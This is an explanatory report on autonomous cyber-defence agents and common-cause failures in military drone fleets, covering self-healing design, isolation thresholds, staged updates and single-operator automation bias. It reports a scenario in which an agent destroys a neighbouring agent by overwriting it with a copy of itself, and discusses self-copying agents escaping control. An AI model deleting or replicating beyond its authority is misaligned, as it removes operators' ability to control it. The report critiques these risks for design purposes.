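Suppose a technician connects an infected maintenance laptop to one of the drones before take-off, and a malicious program gets onto the camera's computer. (The NATO group's example, about a parked vehicle, starts similarly.) An agent on that computer records which files changed but does not yet have grounds to flag them. The rest of the example happens in flight, while the drone is out of contact, and all the times are illustrative.

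1. **0 seconds.** The camera's computer starts trying to connect to the navigation computer, which it has never done before. Sensing picks up the attempts.
2. **1 second.** World state identification compares the attempts with normal traffic and searches the history. It finds that a system file changed during maintenance, although no update was due. The agent now considers the computer probably compromised.
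3. **2 seconds.** The agent blocks the connections, since it can easily undo this, and asks the supervisor's station what to do next.
4. **12 seconds.** No answer has come. Planning proposes three responses: keep the block and watch, restore the file and restart the camera, or land. The flight controls look healthy, so action selection rejects landing and chooses the restart.
5. **15 seconds.** Action execution saves a copy of the suspicious file and the logs for analysts, restores the original file from a protected backup and restarts the camera.
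6. **35 seconds.** The camera is sending images again and the connection attempts have stopped. The agent keeps the block in place as a precaution. If the attempts had resumed, it would have shut the camera down, and the drone would have gone to a landing site.
7. **20 minutes.** The link returns, and the drone reports: "Camera computer probably compromised. File restored, camera working. Connection to navigation still blocked. Check at base."

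At base, technicians examine the saved file, wipe the camera's computer and trace the malware to the laptop. They then check every other drone the laptop connected to. The agent's record of the attack can go to the other agents so that they recognise it sooner.

The drone's loss was limited to 20 seconds of footage because the agent was right about the file. If the change had been a legitimate update that someone forgot to record, the agent would have undone it. The supervisor could correct this after reading the report, so the report should list exactly what the agent changed.

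De Lucia and colleagues describe a faster and more aggressive response. In their 28-second scenario, which also uses invented timings, an agent called Blue-17 detects malware on its own device and asks for instructions. When neither the control centre nor two neighbouring agents answer in time, it isolates the malware. One of the neighbours, Blue-23, then sends a late reply with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 is compromised and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

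An invalid signature is fairly weak grounds for destroying an agent. Blue-23's key might have expired, for example, in which case Blue-17 would have destroyed a healthy agent.

### The agent's limits

The overwriting also seems to break the NATO group's rule that an agent may delete software only on its own computer and under rules of engagement. Kott and colleagues allow an agent to copy itself to another friendly computer in exceptional cases of military necessity, but overwriting Blue-23 both copies one agent and destroys another. A designer would have to decide which rule takes priority, and an assessor could much more easily test the rule restricting deletion to the agent's own computer.

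The group admits that the agent may disable important software or delete data, even on its own computer. This is a nuisance on a parked vehicle, but a drone that loses its navigation software in flight may crash. De Lucia and colleagues add that a false alarm could lead the agent to block messages the mission depends on.

The design provides some protection against this by requiring the agent to estimate the risks and benefits before it destroys anything. Each action must also either finish completely or have no effect, so that a failed repair doesn't leave half a file behind. The agent then checks whether the action worked as expected and changes the plan if it didn't.

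De Lucia and colleagues also suggest that an agent with low or moderate confidence should defer to a human analyst, but a drone out of contact can't do that. It could instead use a milder measure, as Blue-17 did when it wasn't sure about the malware and confined it rather than deleting it. For the example fleet, it would also be sensible to rule out any change to a drone's flight-control software until the drone has landed.

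### Six principles from TNO

All of this depends on the agent noticing the malware. Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026), in *Self-Healing by design*, published in November by the Dutch research institute TNO, describe a method that can work even when nothing looks wrong. It is the fourth of their six principles for systems that recover from attacks by themselves:

1. **Mission and risk awareness.** Designers define what normal behaviour looks like and how to measure it. The software combines the measurements into a "health state" and acts when this crosses a boundary that the owner has set.
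2. **Risk-adaptive functionality.** The system changes what it does as the risk changes. It might cut off one part of a network, or start a fresh copy of a program before stopping the unhealthy one.
3. **Nested defence.** Protection works at every level, from a single component to a whole group of systems, because secure parts don't guarantee a secure whole. Fast local responses handle immediate problems, while a slower central process looks at the wider pattern.
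4. **Periodically secure.** The system regularly returns to a state that its supplier has declared secure.
5. **Proportional response.** The response should do less harm than the threat. An operator may need to keep an important radar running even though it is probably compromised.
6. **As autonomous as possible.** The owner's tolerance for risk limits how much the software may do alone. An owner can start with a low level of autonomy and raise it as the system improves.

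Finner and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy. At the low level, the software mainly keeps logs and may not do anything that could interfere with operations. At the medium level, it can make some changes itself, such as limited configuration changes, but needs a person's approval for several others. At the high level, it can make high-stakes decisions without a person and change its own rules.

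At the low level, a drone that lost contact would only record the break-in. At the high level, the software would write new rules that an assessor couldn't have tested beforehand. The medium level fits the example fleet best, provided the authority table gives the drones standing permission to make the repairs they may need while out of contact.

#### Returning to a secure state

TNO calls its version of the fourth principle "regeneration". The system stops a program at set intervals and restarts it from a clean copy, which removes malware that exists only in the program's memory. Restarting also clears some ordinary software errors.

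Suppose each drone regenerates its camera software every 10 minutes, and each restart takes 20 seconds. Malware that got in at a random moment would last 5 minutes on average and never more than 10, even if the agent never detected it. The fleet would lose about 3% of its footage. If the threat rose and the drones regenerated every 5 minutes, the average would drop to 2.5 minutes and the lost footage would rise to about 7%. The drones should take turns restarting, so that a convoy doesn't pass while all the cameras are off.

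Regeneration doesn't repair the weakness that let the malware in, so the enemy may be able to get in again immediately. The clean copy must be stored where the malware can't reach it, and it is useless if an enemy tampered with it before the fleet received it. Restarting a program can also destroy evidence, so the drone should save its logs first.

#### What the OpPic demonstration showed

Software is harder to restart when someone is using it to steer. TNO built a demonstration called OpPic, inspired by naval radar and air traffic control, in which a user manoeuvres a vehicle using a picture of its route. Two programs each produce a version of the picture, and the user chooses which to display. The primary program is meant to have more features and so be more exposed to bad data, while the alternate is simpler.

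When the primary program is due to restart, OpPic shows a countdown to warn the user that the display is about to switch to the alternate. The user can switch at once or postpone, though not forever. If the user has already chosen the alternate, OpPic delays restarting it, because that choice may mean the primary is unreliable. A small program beside each component applies these rules. Each rule has an event, a condition and an action, such as "the timer has expired", "the user is watching the primary" and "restart the alternate".

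The demonstration is good evidence that designers can fit regeneration into software that has to keep running. It also shows that they need to plan for it early, because the restart rules depend on which picture the user has chosen. But Finner and colleagues report no trial against an attacker and no measurements of speed or reliability, so OpPic doesn't show how much protection regeneration gives. They also left for later work nested defence and the exchange of threat warnings between components, both of which a fleet needs. OpPic also relies on the user to manage the switch, and a supervisor of 100 drones couldn't answer a countdown on each one.

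### When to isolate a drone

If a drone seems to be compromised, it may need to be isolated to protect the rest of the fleet. Its neighbours and the station then ignore its messages and send it nothing sensitive, and the drone follows its lost-contact behaviour.

Isolation has a cost if the drone was healthy, so the decision depends on how probable the compromise is. Let p be that probability, C the cost of isolating a healthy drone, and L the loss from leaving a compromised one connected. On average, isolating costs (1 − p) × C and doing nothing costs p × L. The agents should therefore isolate the drone when:

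p > C ÷ (C + L)

For example, if C is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. At 10%, either choice has an average loss of 0.9.

Even with such a low threshold, a single alarm may not justify isolating a drone. Suppose one drone in 1,000 is compromised, and a check catches 90% of compromised drones but raises an alarm on 1% of healthy ones. After one alarm, the probability that the drone is compromised is only about 8%, so it stays connected. If an independent check with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 89%.

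A drone can act on weaker evidence when the response does less harm. If a 20-second restart would also remove the malware, and the harm from restarting is only 0.1, the threshold for restarting is 0.1 ÷ 9.1, or about 1%. The drone could then restart its software after the first alarm and save isolation for the second.

#### Provoked false alarms

An enemy who can't break into the drones may still be able to make healthy ones look suspicious. Both checks might then raise an alarm on all 100, and applying the rule to each drone would shut down the whole fleet.

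The rule fails here because it treats C as fixed. When one drone is isolated, its neighbours can watch its roads, but when 60 are isolated, many roads go unwatched. If C had risen to 9 by then, the threshold would be 50%. Recalculating C after each isolation would help, but the enemy could still exceed a 50% threshold by causing enough convincing alarms.

A cap of, say, 10 simultaneous isolations limits what the enemy can gain this way. The drones most likely to be compromised should be isolated first, and an 11th alarm should trigger a single urgent request to the supervisor about the whole group. Drones out of contact can't count isolations across the fleet, so the supervisor could divide the fleet into groups of 10 before launch and let each group isolate one member.

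The cap has a serious drawback if the attack is real. If the enemy has compromised 40 drones and the fleet isolates only 10, the other 30 cause a loss of 30 × 9, or 270. In a false attack on all 100 drones, the cap prevents 90 unnecessary isolations, which saves only 90 if C stays at 1. On those figures, the cap would be worth having only if false attacks were more than three times as likely as real ones.

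The cap is more attractive than this for two reasons. Losing the whole fleet would almost certainly be much more than 100 times as bad as losing one drone. The fleet can also restrict suspicious drones without isolating them, for example by using their position reports to avoid collisions and ignoring everything else they send. If that cut the loss from each compromised drone from 9 to 2, the total loss from the 30 drones would be 60, and the cap would be worth having even if real attacks were somewhat more common than false ones.

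### Contests and simulations

The published test closest to the example fleet is the third CAGE Challenge, one of a series of contests in which entrants train a "blue" software agent to defend a simulated network from "red" attackers. The first two challenges used a small company network. In the third, several agents had to defend an ad-hoc drone network, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). Drones in such a network pass messages directly to each other without a fixed base station, so a compromised drone may be handling its neighbours' traffic.

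The fourth challenge, the basis of several evaluations in 2025 and 2026, returned to ground networks but made them harder to defend. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes two deployed military networks, a headquarters network, and a contractor's network where the attacker starts. Ordinary users occasionally fall for a phishing message and let the attacker into another computer. The simulation has a planning phase and two missions, each with different limits on communication between parts of the network. A run lasts 500 steps, and no defender can see the whole network.

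The defenders lose points when users can't work, whether the attacker caused the problem or the defenders did, for instance by blocking a network or taking a computer out of service to restore it. This is the same trade-off as in the isolation rule. The contest's designers in effect choose C and L when they set the penalties, and an agent trained on them learns how cautious to be. An agent with an excellent score could still isolate far too many drones if isolation did more harm in practice than the contest assumed.

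A CAGE score is a total of such penalties, so it can rank defenders on one scenario but doesn't give the share of attacks they would stop in a real fleet. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits the fourth CAGE challenge, the defenders used as its reference points and the published tables of results.

The simulator also simplifies actions by moving in discrete steps and giving each action fixed conditions and effects. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) notes that researchers can then test a trained agent on virtual machines, which is more realistic. But these tests don't reproduce the physical risks of a failed restart, which could make an aircraft crash.

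In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which tested a different skill, the finalists' systems found, proved and fixed software flaws in real time without human help. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, considers the contest proof that automated cyber defence is feasible. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, also required systems to find and patch flaws.

Automatic patching would help a fleet, because an enemy can exploit a known flaw until someone fixes it. Ko cites a 2018 average of 39 days to patch a vulnerable system, and warns that operators often can't stop critical systems to install a patch. Technicians can patch a reconnaissance drone between flights. But Kott and colleagues point out that finding flaws in friendly software is a different job from defeating malware already inside a system.

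A buyer would learn more from the experiments that the NATO group proposed. In the first, agents and experienced human defenders would each plan how to repair a compromised system, and evaluators would compare the plans. In a later one, the malware would change its behaviour, and the agent would have to restore acceptable performance within a few attempts. In the last, several agents would have to solve a problem that none could solve alone.

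Théron and Kott wrote in 2019 that daily military use was at least 10 to 15 years away, or 2029 to 2034 at the earliest. AI has improved greatly since then, so that estimate may be too pessimistic about what the software can do. But Finner and colleagues found in 2026 that most knowledge in the field was still conceptual and few implementations were available.

### Whether the agents are a danger themselves

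A program that hides from other software, deletes files and acts without asking resembles malware. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that militaries could lose control of such programs, with catastrophic results. They worry mainly about agents built to attack. Unlike a rogue drone, software that copies itself across many networks doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition, and defenders might never be sure they had removed every copy. Dubber and Lazar also expect governments to field these agents before testing them fully, because they fear falling behind rivals.

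An agent that can act only on one drone's computer is much less dangerous than one that can copy itself to others. But the NATO design doesn't rule out copying, and the 28-second scenario depends on it. An appendix to Kott and colleagues' report acknowledges the danger and cites the Morris worm and Stuxnet, two programs that spread beyond their intended networks. It suggests requiring several devices to approve each transfer and having an agent delete itself if it finds itself outside its own network, but says these safeguards need more research.

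Kott and colleagues respond to the older criticism of "good viruses", programs that spread to do something useful. They argue that their agent isn't a virus because it spreads only under explicit conditions and only among authorised computers. They also repeat their argument that an enemy could do worse harm if the agent weren't there.

The first part of the reply depends on the software that enforces the conditions, and a bug or an enemy could trigger copying at the wrong time. The second part is a good argument for having an agent, but not for letting it copy itself. The example fleet could do without copying if each drone carried its own clean copy of the agent in memory that malware can't change, and restarted from that. Drones could no longer rescue a neighbour whose agent was beyond repair, but technicians could do this at base.

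Even an agent that can't spread needs administrator rights over its computer, so an enemy who took control of it would have those rights too. Théron and Kott expect agents to be the first target of enemy malware. The NATO design requires the agent to provide data on request to help a controller judge whether to trust it, but a compromised agent could presumably send false data.

Dubber and Lazar don't oppose automated defence and recommend more research on it. They also recommend divided networks and manual overrides for power and water systems. A drone could have similar protection, with a physical switch to reset the agent and a separate computer, which the agent can't alter, to run the flight controls. Another appendix to the NATO report suggests the same kind of separation for armed systems, where a person or simpler software controls the weapons and the agent has no physical access to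 them.

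## Stopping one fault from disabling the whole fleet

The cyber-defence agents on the 100 reconnaissance drones are copies of one program. If that program has a flaw that makes it shut down healthy navigation software under some rare condition, all 100 drones have the flaw. A condition that reaches them all could then bring down the whole fleet within seconds. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several devices fail from one shared cause.

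### Why identical drones fail together

Militaries buy identical drones because one design is cheaper to build, repair and teach. Their motors wear out at different times, but a software flaw is present in every copy of the program from installation and has no effect until certain conditions trigger it.

On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that testing hadn't revealed how crossing the date line would affect the software, even though everyone knew the line was there. The fault hit all eight aircraft, so having more than one gave no protection. For armed machines, CNAS concludes that militaries must consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do if they failed together.

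In May 2025, a similar problem affected over a dozen drone boats running Lattice, software from the American firm Anduril. The boats automatically went idle because they weren't following their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. According to Anduril's account, reported by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, crews had to tow several uncrewed vessels to shore after a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. This is probably the same incident. Going idle is a sensible safe state for one boat, but if a dozen do it at once, the exercise stops and crews have to retrieve them.

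Identical drones are also affected by the same outside factors, such as a satellite network, a map, the supervisor's commands and the weather. A mistake in the map affects all 100 drones even if their software is perfect.

### Why spare drones don't solve the problem

Suppose, for illustration, that a mission needs 90 of the 100 drones and that each works with a probability of 0.95. If failures are independent, meaning that one drone's failure makes no other failure more likely, the mission fails only when 11 or more drones happen to fail by themselves:

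mission failure = sum, for k from 11 to 100, of C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k) = 1.1%

Here k is the number of failed drones, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones from 100.

Now add a 2% chance of a shared failure that stops every drone:

mission failure = 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.011) = 3.1%

| Fleet (illustrative; the mission needs 90 drones) | Chance of a shared failure | Mission fails |
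|---|---|---|
| 100 drones, each 0.95 reliable | 0 | 1.1% |
| 100 drones, each 0.95 reliable | 2% | 3.1% |
| 110 drones, each 0.95 reliable | 2% | 2.0% |
| 100 drones, each 0.99 reliable | 2% | 2.0% |
| 100 drones, each 0.95 reliable | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Ten spare drones cut the risk from independent failures to less than one in a million, but the mission still fails 2% of the time because a shared failure stops the spares too. Making each drone five times less likely to fail has almost the same result. Cutting the chance of a shared failure from 2% to 0.5% lowers the risk of mission failure more than either change, even with each drone's individual reliability unchanged.

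*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the same formula for robots that would service computers in orbit. If independent failures alone would leave enough robots working 99.95% of the time, a shared failure with a probability of 0.1% lowers that figure to below 99.9%. The paper concludes that extra robots can't make up for a shared failure, and that the fleet needs independent power and recovery software.

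The 2% is the least reliable number in the calculation. Shared failures are rare, so a fleet's own records provide little evidence of how often to expect one, and revealing one through testing takes many tests.

Average reliability figures can also hide shared failures. Suppose one fleet of 100 drones loses one drone on every mission, and another loses all 100 on one mission in 100. Both are 99% reliable per drone, but only the second ever fails a mission that needs 90 drones. A buyer should therefore ask how many drones were out of action at the same time, as well as how many failed in total.

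### The Starlink outage of August 2025

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, is hard for an enemy to destroy because it has close to 10,000 satellites. But the whole network went down in August 2025 during a US Navy test off California. About two dozen drone boats lost contact with their operators and drifted for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which carried a Reuters report based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

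As far as the report shows, the boats themselves were in working order. Extra boats on the same network would have drifted too.

In April 2025, Starlink had already had trouble carrying all the data needed to control several boats and flying drones during tests. A Navy safety report concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". In the weeks before the August outage, an intermittent connection disrupted another series of tests, and the cause wasn't immediately clear.

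The April problem differs from an outage because the fleet itself causes it. Suppose a link can carry 200 megabits per second and each drone sends 4 megabits per second of video. Fifty drones fill the link, and when the 51st joins, messages from all of them may start to arrive late. A test with 10 drones would not reveal this. If the drones sent still pictures except when the supervisor asked for video, the link could support many more drones, but the supervisor would see less.

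An advertised uptime figure doesn't rule out fleet-wide outages. Futurism's *Hefty Payload* quotes Starlink's claim of more than 99.9% average uptime. At 99.9% uptime, a network is down for almost nine hours a year, so it could disconnect a whole fleet for an hour eight times a year and still meet that standard.

Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the military should accept this risk because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. Accepting it is reasonable for a fleet that can work usefully for an hour without contact, but much less so for boats that stop and drift when they lose it. An accidental outage will probably come at a quiet moment, but an enemy would try to cause one during an attack. The supplier could also cut the connection. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had unexpectedly switched off access for Ukrainian troops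 who were trying to retake territory.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The two best-documented examples of a shared failure, a bad security update and a drone light show, are both civilian, and neither involved an enemy.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for intruders, much as a cyber-defence agent would. It released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Many of the devices restarted and crashed repeatedly. This shared failure did great harm even though it affected less than 1% of all Windows devices, a figure that TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* attributes to Microsoft.

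CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The update contained rules for recognising attacks. Rules of this kind had 21 fields, but the program on each computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list. Because part of the program ran inside the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

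Several kinds of testing had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, and the tool that checked each update was designed for a program that supplied 21 values. The first several updates of this kind had also worked on customers' machines, which must have looked like good evidence that the design was sound.

CrowdStrike describes the rules as configuration data, not code. A drone's map, list of landing sites or table of permitted actions is also data, and the drone might receive a new version in flight. A military that tests new programs carefully but sends out new data untested could disable its fleet in the same way.

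By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the affected software was back online. A fleet whose drones couldn't start would have stayed on the ground until technicians repaired them. If each repair took 15 minutes, one technician would need 25 hours to repair 100 drones.

### The Melbourne drone show of July 2023

On 14 July 2023, 500 small drones took off from a wharf in Melbourne for a 10-minute light show, and 427 ended up in the harbour. One pilot was in command, a copilot watched the swarm and the airspace, and hired crew looked after the ground. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), found that wind had overpowered the drones.

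The drones all had the same wind limit, 8 metres a second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 metres a second at ground level. The pilot knew the wind was probably stronger higher up but didn't check. The company's wind plan included the option of sending up a single weather drone to check, but the pilot didn't know this.

The pilot had also spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show's flight paths to avoid a boat's mast. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the task could have done it in about 5 minutes.

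The failure took just over two and a half minutes from the launch command:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:35 | The control screen shows wind of 9.9 metres a second, above the limit; 85 drones are showing errors |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically moves out towards the show area, where the wind reaches 18.5 metres a second |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but hasn't selected any, so nothing happens |
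| 18:31:48 | The pilot repeats the order, and it reaches every drone still connected |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The control computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The pilot had 36 seconds between the reading of 9.9 and the move over the water. Neither the pilot nor the copilot knew that the screen displayed wind speed, and the software didn't sound an alarm when the wind passed the limit. Instead, it showed hundreds of separate errors, mostly for drones that were out of position. At one point, 397 drones had that error. A single "wind above limit" message would have been far more useful than separate reports of the wind's effects on each drone.

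Ordering the drones to hold position couldn't save them either. Even at full power, their motors couldn't keep them both in place against the wind and in the air, so they sank into the water. By the time the pilot understood how serious the problem was, no single command could have brought the swarm home. Ordering all 500 to return would probably have caused many collisions, because they had no sensors for avoiding each other.

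The example fleet would be less exposed to collisions, since its drones fly far apart rather than 1.5 metres apart. But all 100 would still share the same wind limit, and a storm could reach them all within minutes. After the accident, the show's operator began sending up single drones to test the wind. It also added several points during launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

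### How one drone's fault reaches the others

The wind hit all the Melbourne drones at once, but some of the damage spread from drone to drone as those in the upper layers fell onto those in the lower layers. Machines that coordinate can also spread a fault without touching, when one acts on another's error.

Suppose interference causes a reconnaissance drone to miscalculate its position by a kilometre, so it reports a convoy on the wrong road. A nearby drone passes the report on before checking it and flies over to look, leaving its own road unwatched. Two more drones then move to cover the gap. Only the first drone has a fault, but four are now in the wrong place.

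Whether an error like this dies out depends on how many other drones each recipient passes it to. Call that average r. If r is below 1, the average number of drones affected, including the first, is:

drones affected = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If each drone sends its reports to four others, and each of those believes and repeats a false one 20% of the time, r is 4 × 0.2, or 0.8, and an error affects five drones on average. At 30%, r is 1.2. About 60% of errors would still die out early, but the rest would keep spreading until they ran out of drones to reach. A small increase in how readily the drones believe each other can therefore turn a local mistake into one that affects much of the fleet. (The calculation assumes that each report reaches drones that haven't already heard it, which becomes less true as the error spreads.)

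The designer can lower r by making each drone check a report with its own camera before repeating it. The check takes time, so it also slows the spread of real warnings. Each report should also identify the drone that made the original observation. Otherwise, a drone that receives the same mistake from three neighbours may treat it as three separate sightings.

A fault can also spread by adding to the other drones' workload. If 20 drones land, the rest fly further to cover the missing drones' roads and use up their batteries sooner. Some of them then land early, which leaves more work for those still flying. To stop this, the fleet needs a limit on how much extra work each drone can be given, even if that leaves some roads unwatched.

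*Failure-Sentient Composition For Swarm-Based Drone Services* (2023), a paper on delivery drones, argues that a failure within a swarm is more serious than the failure of a single drone, and describes research on such failures as still at an early stage. Most of that research concerned broken links between the drones and a lead drone. Relying on a lead drone adds another way for one fault to disable the whole fleet, unless a different drone can take over.

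### Staged updates and automatic rollback

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release updates in stages instead of to everyone at once. It now tests each update on a small group of machines, then releases it to successively larger groups. After each release, it waits and collects data before continuing, and it withdraws the update if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates.

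For the example fleet, technicians might update two drones, then 20, then the remaining 78. If a bad update disables two drones during a mission that needs 90, the chance of mission failure rises from 1.1% to 5.7%, assuming no other shared failure. If it disables five, the chance rises to 34%. Technicians should therefore keep the first group very small or test the update between missions.

A drone that does get a bad update can automatically return to the old version, which it keeps in a separate part of its memory. After the drone restarts on the ground, it has perhaps a minute to confirm that its sensors, radio and motors respond under the new version. If it can't, a small start-up program loads the old one. That could break the kind of restart loop that affected CrowdStrike's customers' computers. Because the start-up program is identical on every drone, a fault in it could disable the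 whole fleet, so it should be simple and technicians should seldom change it.

Staging delays updates. If each group flies for a day before the next one gets the update, the last 78 drones wait two days. That is a serious drawback when the update fixes a weakness that an enemy is already using. Until every drone is updated, those running different versions must be able to process each other's messages.

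Staging also works only if the fault appears in the first group. A first group would have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed machines soon after they received the new rules. But two F-22s flying near their home base for a month would not have exposed the date line fault. The first drones to get an update should therefore do as many different tasks as possible.

### Signed software

The maker of signed software adds a code that only its secret key can produce, and each drone checks the code before installing anything. This would stop an infected maintenance laptop from installing malware disguised as an official update.

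A signature shows who made the software but doesn't show that it works. CrowdStrike's bad update came from CrowdStrike itself, so a signature check would have let it through. Signing also gives the whole fleet a new shared weakness, because an enemy who steals the key can send malware that every drone will accept. Requiring signatures from two people who keep their keys in different places makes this attack much harder, but an urgent repair then has to wait for both of them.

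Old software versions still have valid signatures, so an enemy might install one to bring back a weakness that an update had fixed. A drone should therefore roll back only to a version on an approved list.

### A second communication path

The Navy's boats might have kept working through the Starlink outage if they could have switched to another network. Suppose each of two networks is down 0.1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together only 0.0001% of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. But if one in ten of the first network's outages also disables the second, both are down together 0.01% of the time, 100 times as much.

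Two networks may fail together if they share a ground station or an antenna on the drone, or if both are within range of the same jammer. The Navy's safety report of April 2025 faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat as well as Starlink, so buying from several suppliers isn't enough by itself.

A second radio adds weight and uses power, which shortens a small drone's flights. The backup network is often slower than the main one, so if all 100 drones switch to it at once and keep sending video, they may overload it within seconds. They should send only short messages on the backup, such as positions and urgent requests. An assessor can test this simply by switching off the main network while the whole fleet is in the air.

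### Varied hardware and software

If half the fleet uses different software, one flaw is less likely to stop all 100 drones. Whether this helps depends on how useful the remaining 50 would be.

Suppose the fleet has two types of drone, 50 of each, and each type has its own 2% chance of a shared failure:

| Fleet (illustrative) | Mission needs 90 drones | Mission needs 45 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 identical drones | Fails 3.1% of the time | Fails 2.0% of the time |
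| 50 each of two types | Fails 5.1% of the time | Fails 0.2% of the time |

A mission that needs 90 drones is more likely to fail with two types of drone than with one, because a shared failure in either type would end it. If 45 drones are enough, the mission can usually continue with one type, and using two types cuts the risk of mission failure by about a factor of ten. A military that needs 90 drones and wants this protection would have to buy about 100 of each type, doubling the size of its fleet.

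Two types also need two sets of spare parts, tests and updates. The types may be less independent than assumed in the table. Two teams working from the same specification can make the same mistake, and both types may use the same map and satellite navigation.

A cheaper option is to vary only the parts that matter most. Within a single drone, one example is an independent monitor, a simpler system that can overrule the main computer. But Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that their reliability estimate for such a design assumes the monitor and the main computer fail independently. On a real drone, a shared power supply or timing signal could stop both.

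### Subgroups and limits on commands

Splitting the fleet into groups is usually cheaper than buying a second type of drone. The 100 drones could form 10 groups of 10, each with its own radio channel and security keys. If a group's drones began to spread false reports, the supervisor could cut off the whole group. Any group that lost contact with the rest could continue its own task.

Groups also make spare drones useful again. If a fault stops one group of 10, a fleet of 100 has 90 left and needs all of them to work, so the mission would succeed only 1% of the time. A fleet of 110 would have 100 left and succeed 98.9% of the time. But the spares help only if the fault stays within one group. Separate radio channels won't contain a software flaw that all the groups share, unless the groups also get their updates at different times.

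Isolating groups of drones from each other weakens coordination between them. If drones in one group can't exchange reports with those in the next, the fleet may lose track of a convoy that crosses the boundary. Letting a few drones in each group pass short, checked messages to other groups is a reasonable compromise.

Limits on commands protect the fleet from the supervisor's mistakes and from anyone who takes over the supervisor's station. A routine order, such as a change of search area, could apply to only one group unless the supervisor confirmed that it was for the whole fleet. Even then, the software could send the order to one group at a time, waiting 30 seconds after each to check for signs of trouble. With 10 groups, the last would get the order four and a half minutes after the first.

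That is too slow for some orders. If friendly helicopters are about to enter the area, every drone needs to leave the helicopters' airspace immediately. The designer should let a few emergency orders reach the whole fleet at once, but only after testing what happens when all the drones obey together.

Launching in groups would limit the damage from bad weather or a bad mission plan. If the Melbourne software had sent up one layer of 50 drones and waited a minute before launching more, the pilot would have seen them struggling while the other 450 were still on the wharf. But launching in groups also reduces the time the whole fleet can fly together. If the example fleet launched 10 drones every 30 seconds and each battery lasted 20 minutes, the first group would have used nearly a quarter of its charge before the last one took off.

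## Replacing the checks that a crew used to make

A good colleague catches many errors, and a fleet with one supervisor loses that protection unless its designers replace it. A second person won't catch every mistake, however. The Melbourne drone show had a pilot and a copilot, and neither knew that the control screen displayed the wind speed.

Suppose two people used to run the 100 reconnaissance drones, and now only one does. (As before, all figures for this fleet are illustrative.)

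| What the second person did | Example | Possible replacement | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a slip | The supervisor swaps two digits in a map reference | Software checks the order against limits and shows the new area on a map | A wrong area that looks reasonable |
| Questioned an order | "Why send 40 drones to one road?" | Unusual orders need a second approval | A bad order that looks routine |
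| Compared the display with the world | The screen shows light wind, but the trees are bending | A different sensor, or a call to the launch crew | Conditions far from any sensor or person |
| Remembered context | The white trucks on the north road deliver aid | Notes attached to the map, with expiry dates | Anything nobody thought to write down |
| Refused | "I won't send them over that camp" | Fixed limits in the software, or a second approval | Most orders that nobody foresaw |

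Checks for slips are the easiest to replace, because software can compare every order with fixed limits. It is much harder to replace checks that depend on context. The supervisor can add a note about the aid trucks, but will do so only if it seems worth adding at the time, and someone has to delete the note when the deliveries stop.

There is no good technical substitute for a crew member's ability to refuse an order. A crew member can object to an order that nobody foresaw, while software can block only what someone foresaw well enough to write a rule against, and whoever controls the rules can change them. An unlawful order also needs the cooperation of many people when 100 drones need 100 pilots, but it may need only one person's when a single supervisor runs them all.

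### Automation bias and boredom

The person who remains may also check less carefully than before because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings and colleagues consider this bias more likely when software acts unless a person vetoes the action.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't cure the bias toward accepting a computer's recommendations. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised four, six or eight armed drones and could accept, reject or replace each plan that the software proposed. Because the proposals were usually correct, people got used to accepting them automatically, and at higher levels of automation the drones destroyed more things that weren't targets. Cummings and colleagues don't give the size of the increase,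 so the experiment is evidence that the bias exists but not of how much harm it does. The designers eventually settled on four drones per person. Cummings and colleagues also cite laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

If the software sends 50 proposals an hour and is right 98% of the time, about one proposal an hour is wrong. At 99.8%, a supervisor might work a whole shift without seeing a wrong one. As the software improves, the supervisor has less reason to look for mistakes and less practice at finding them.

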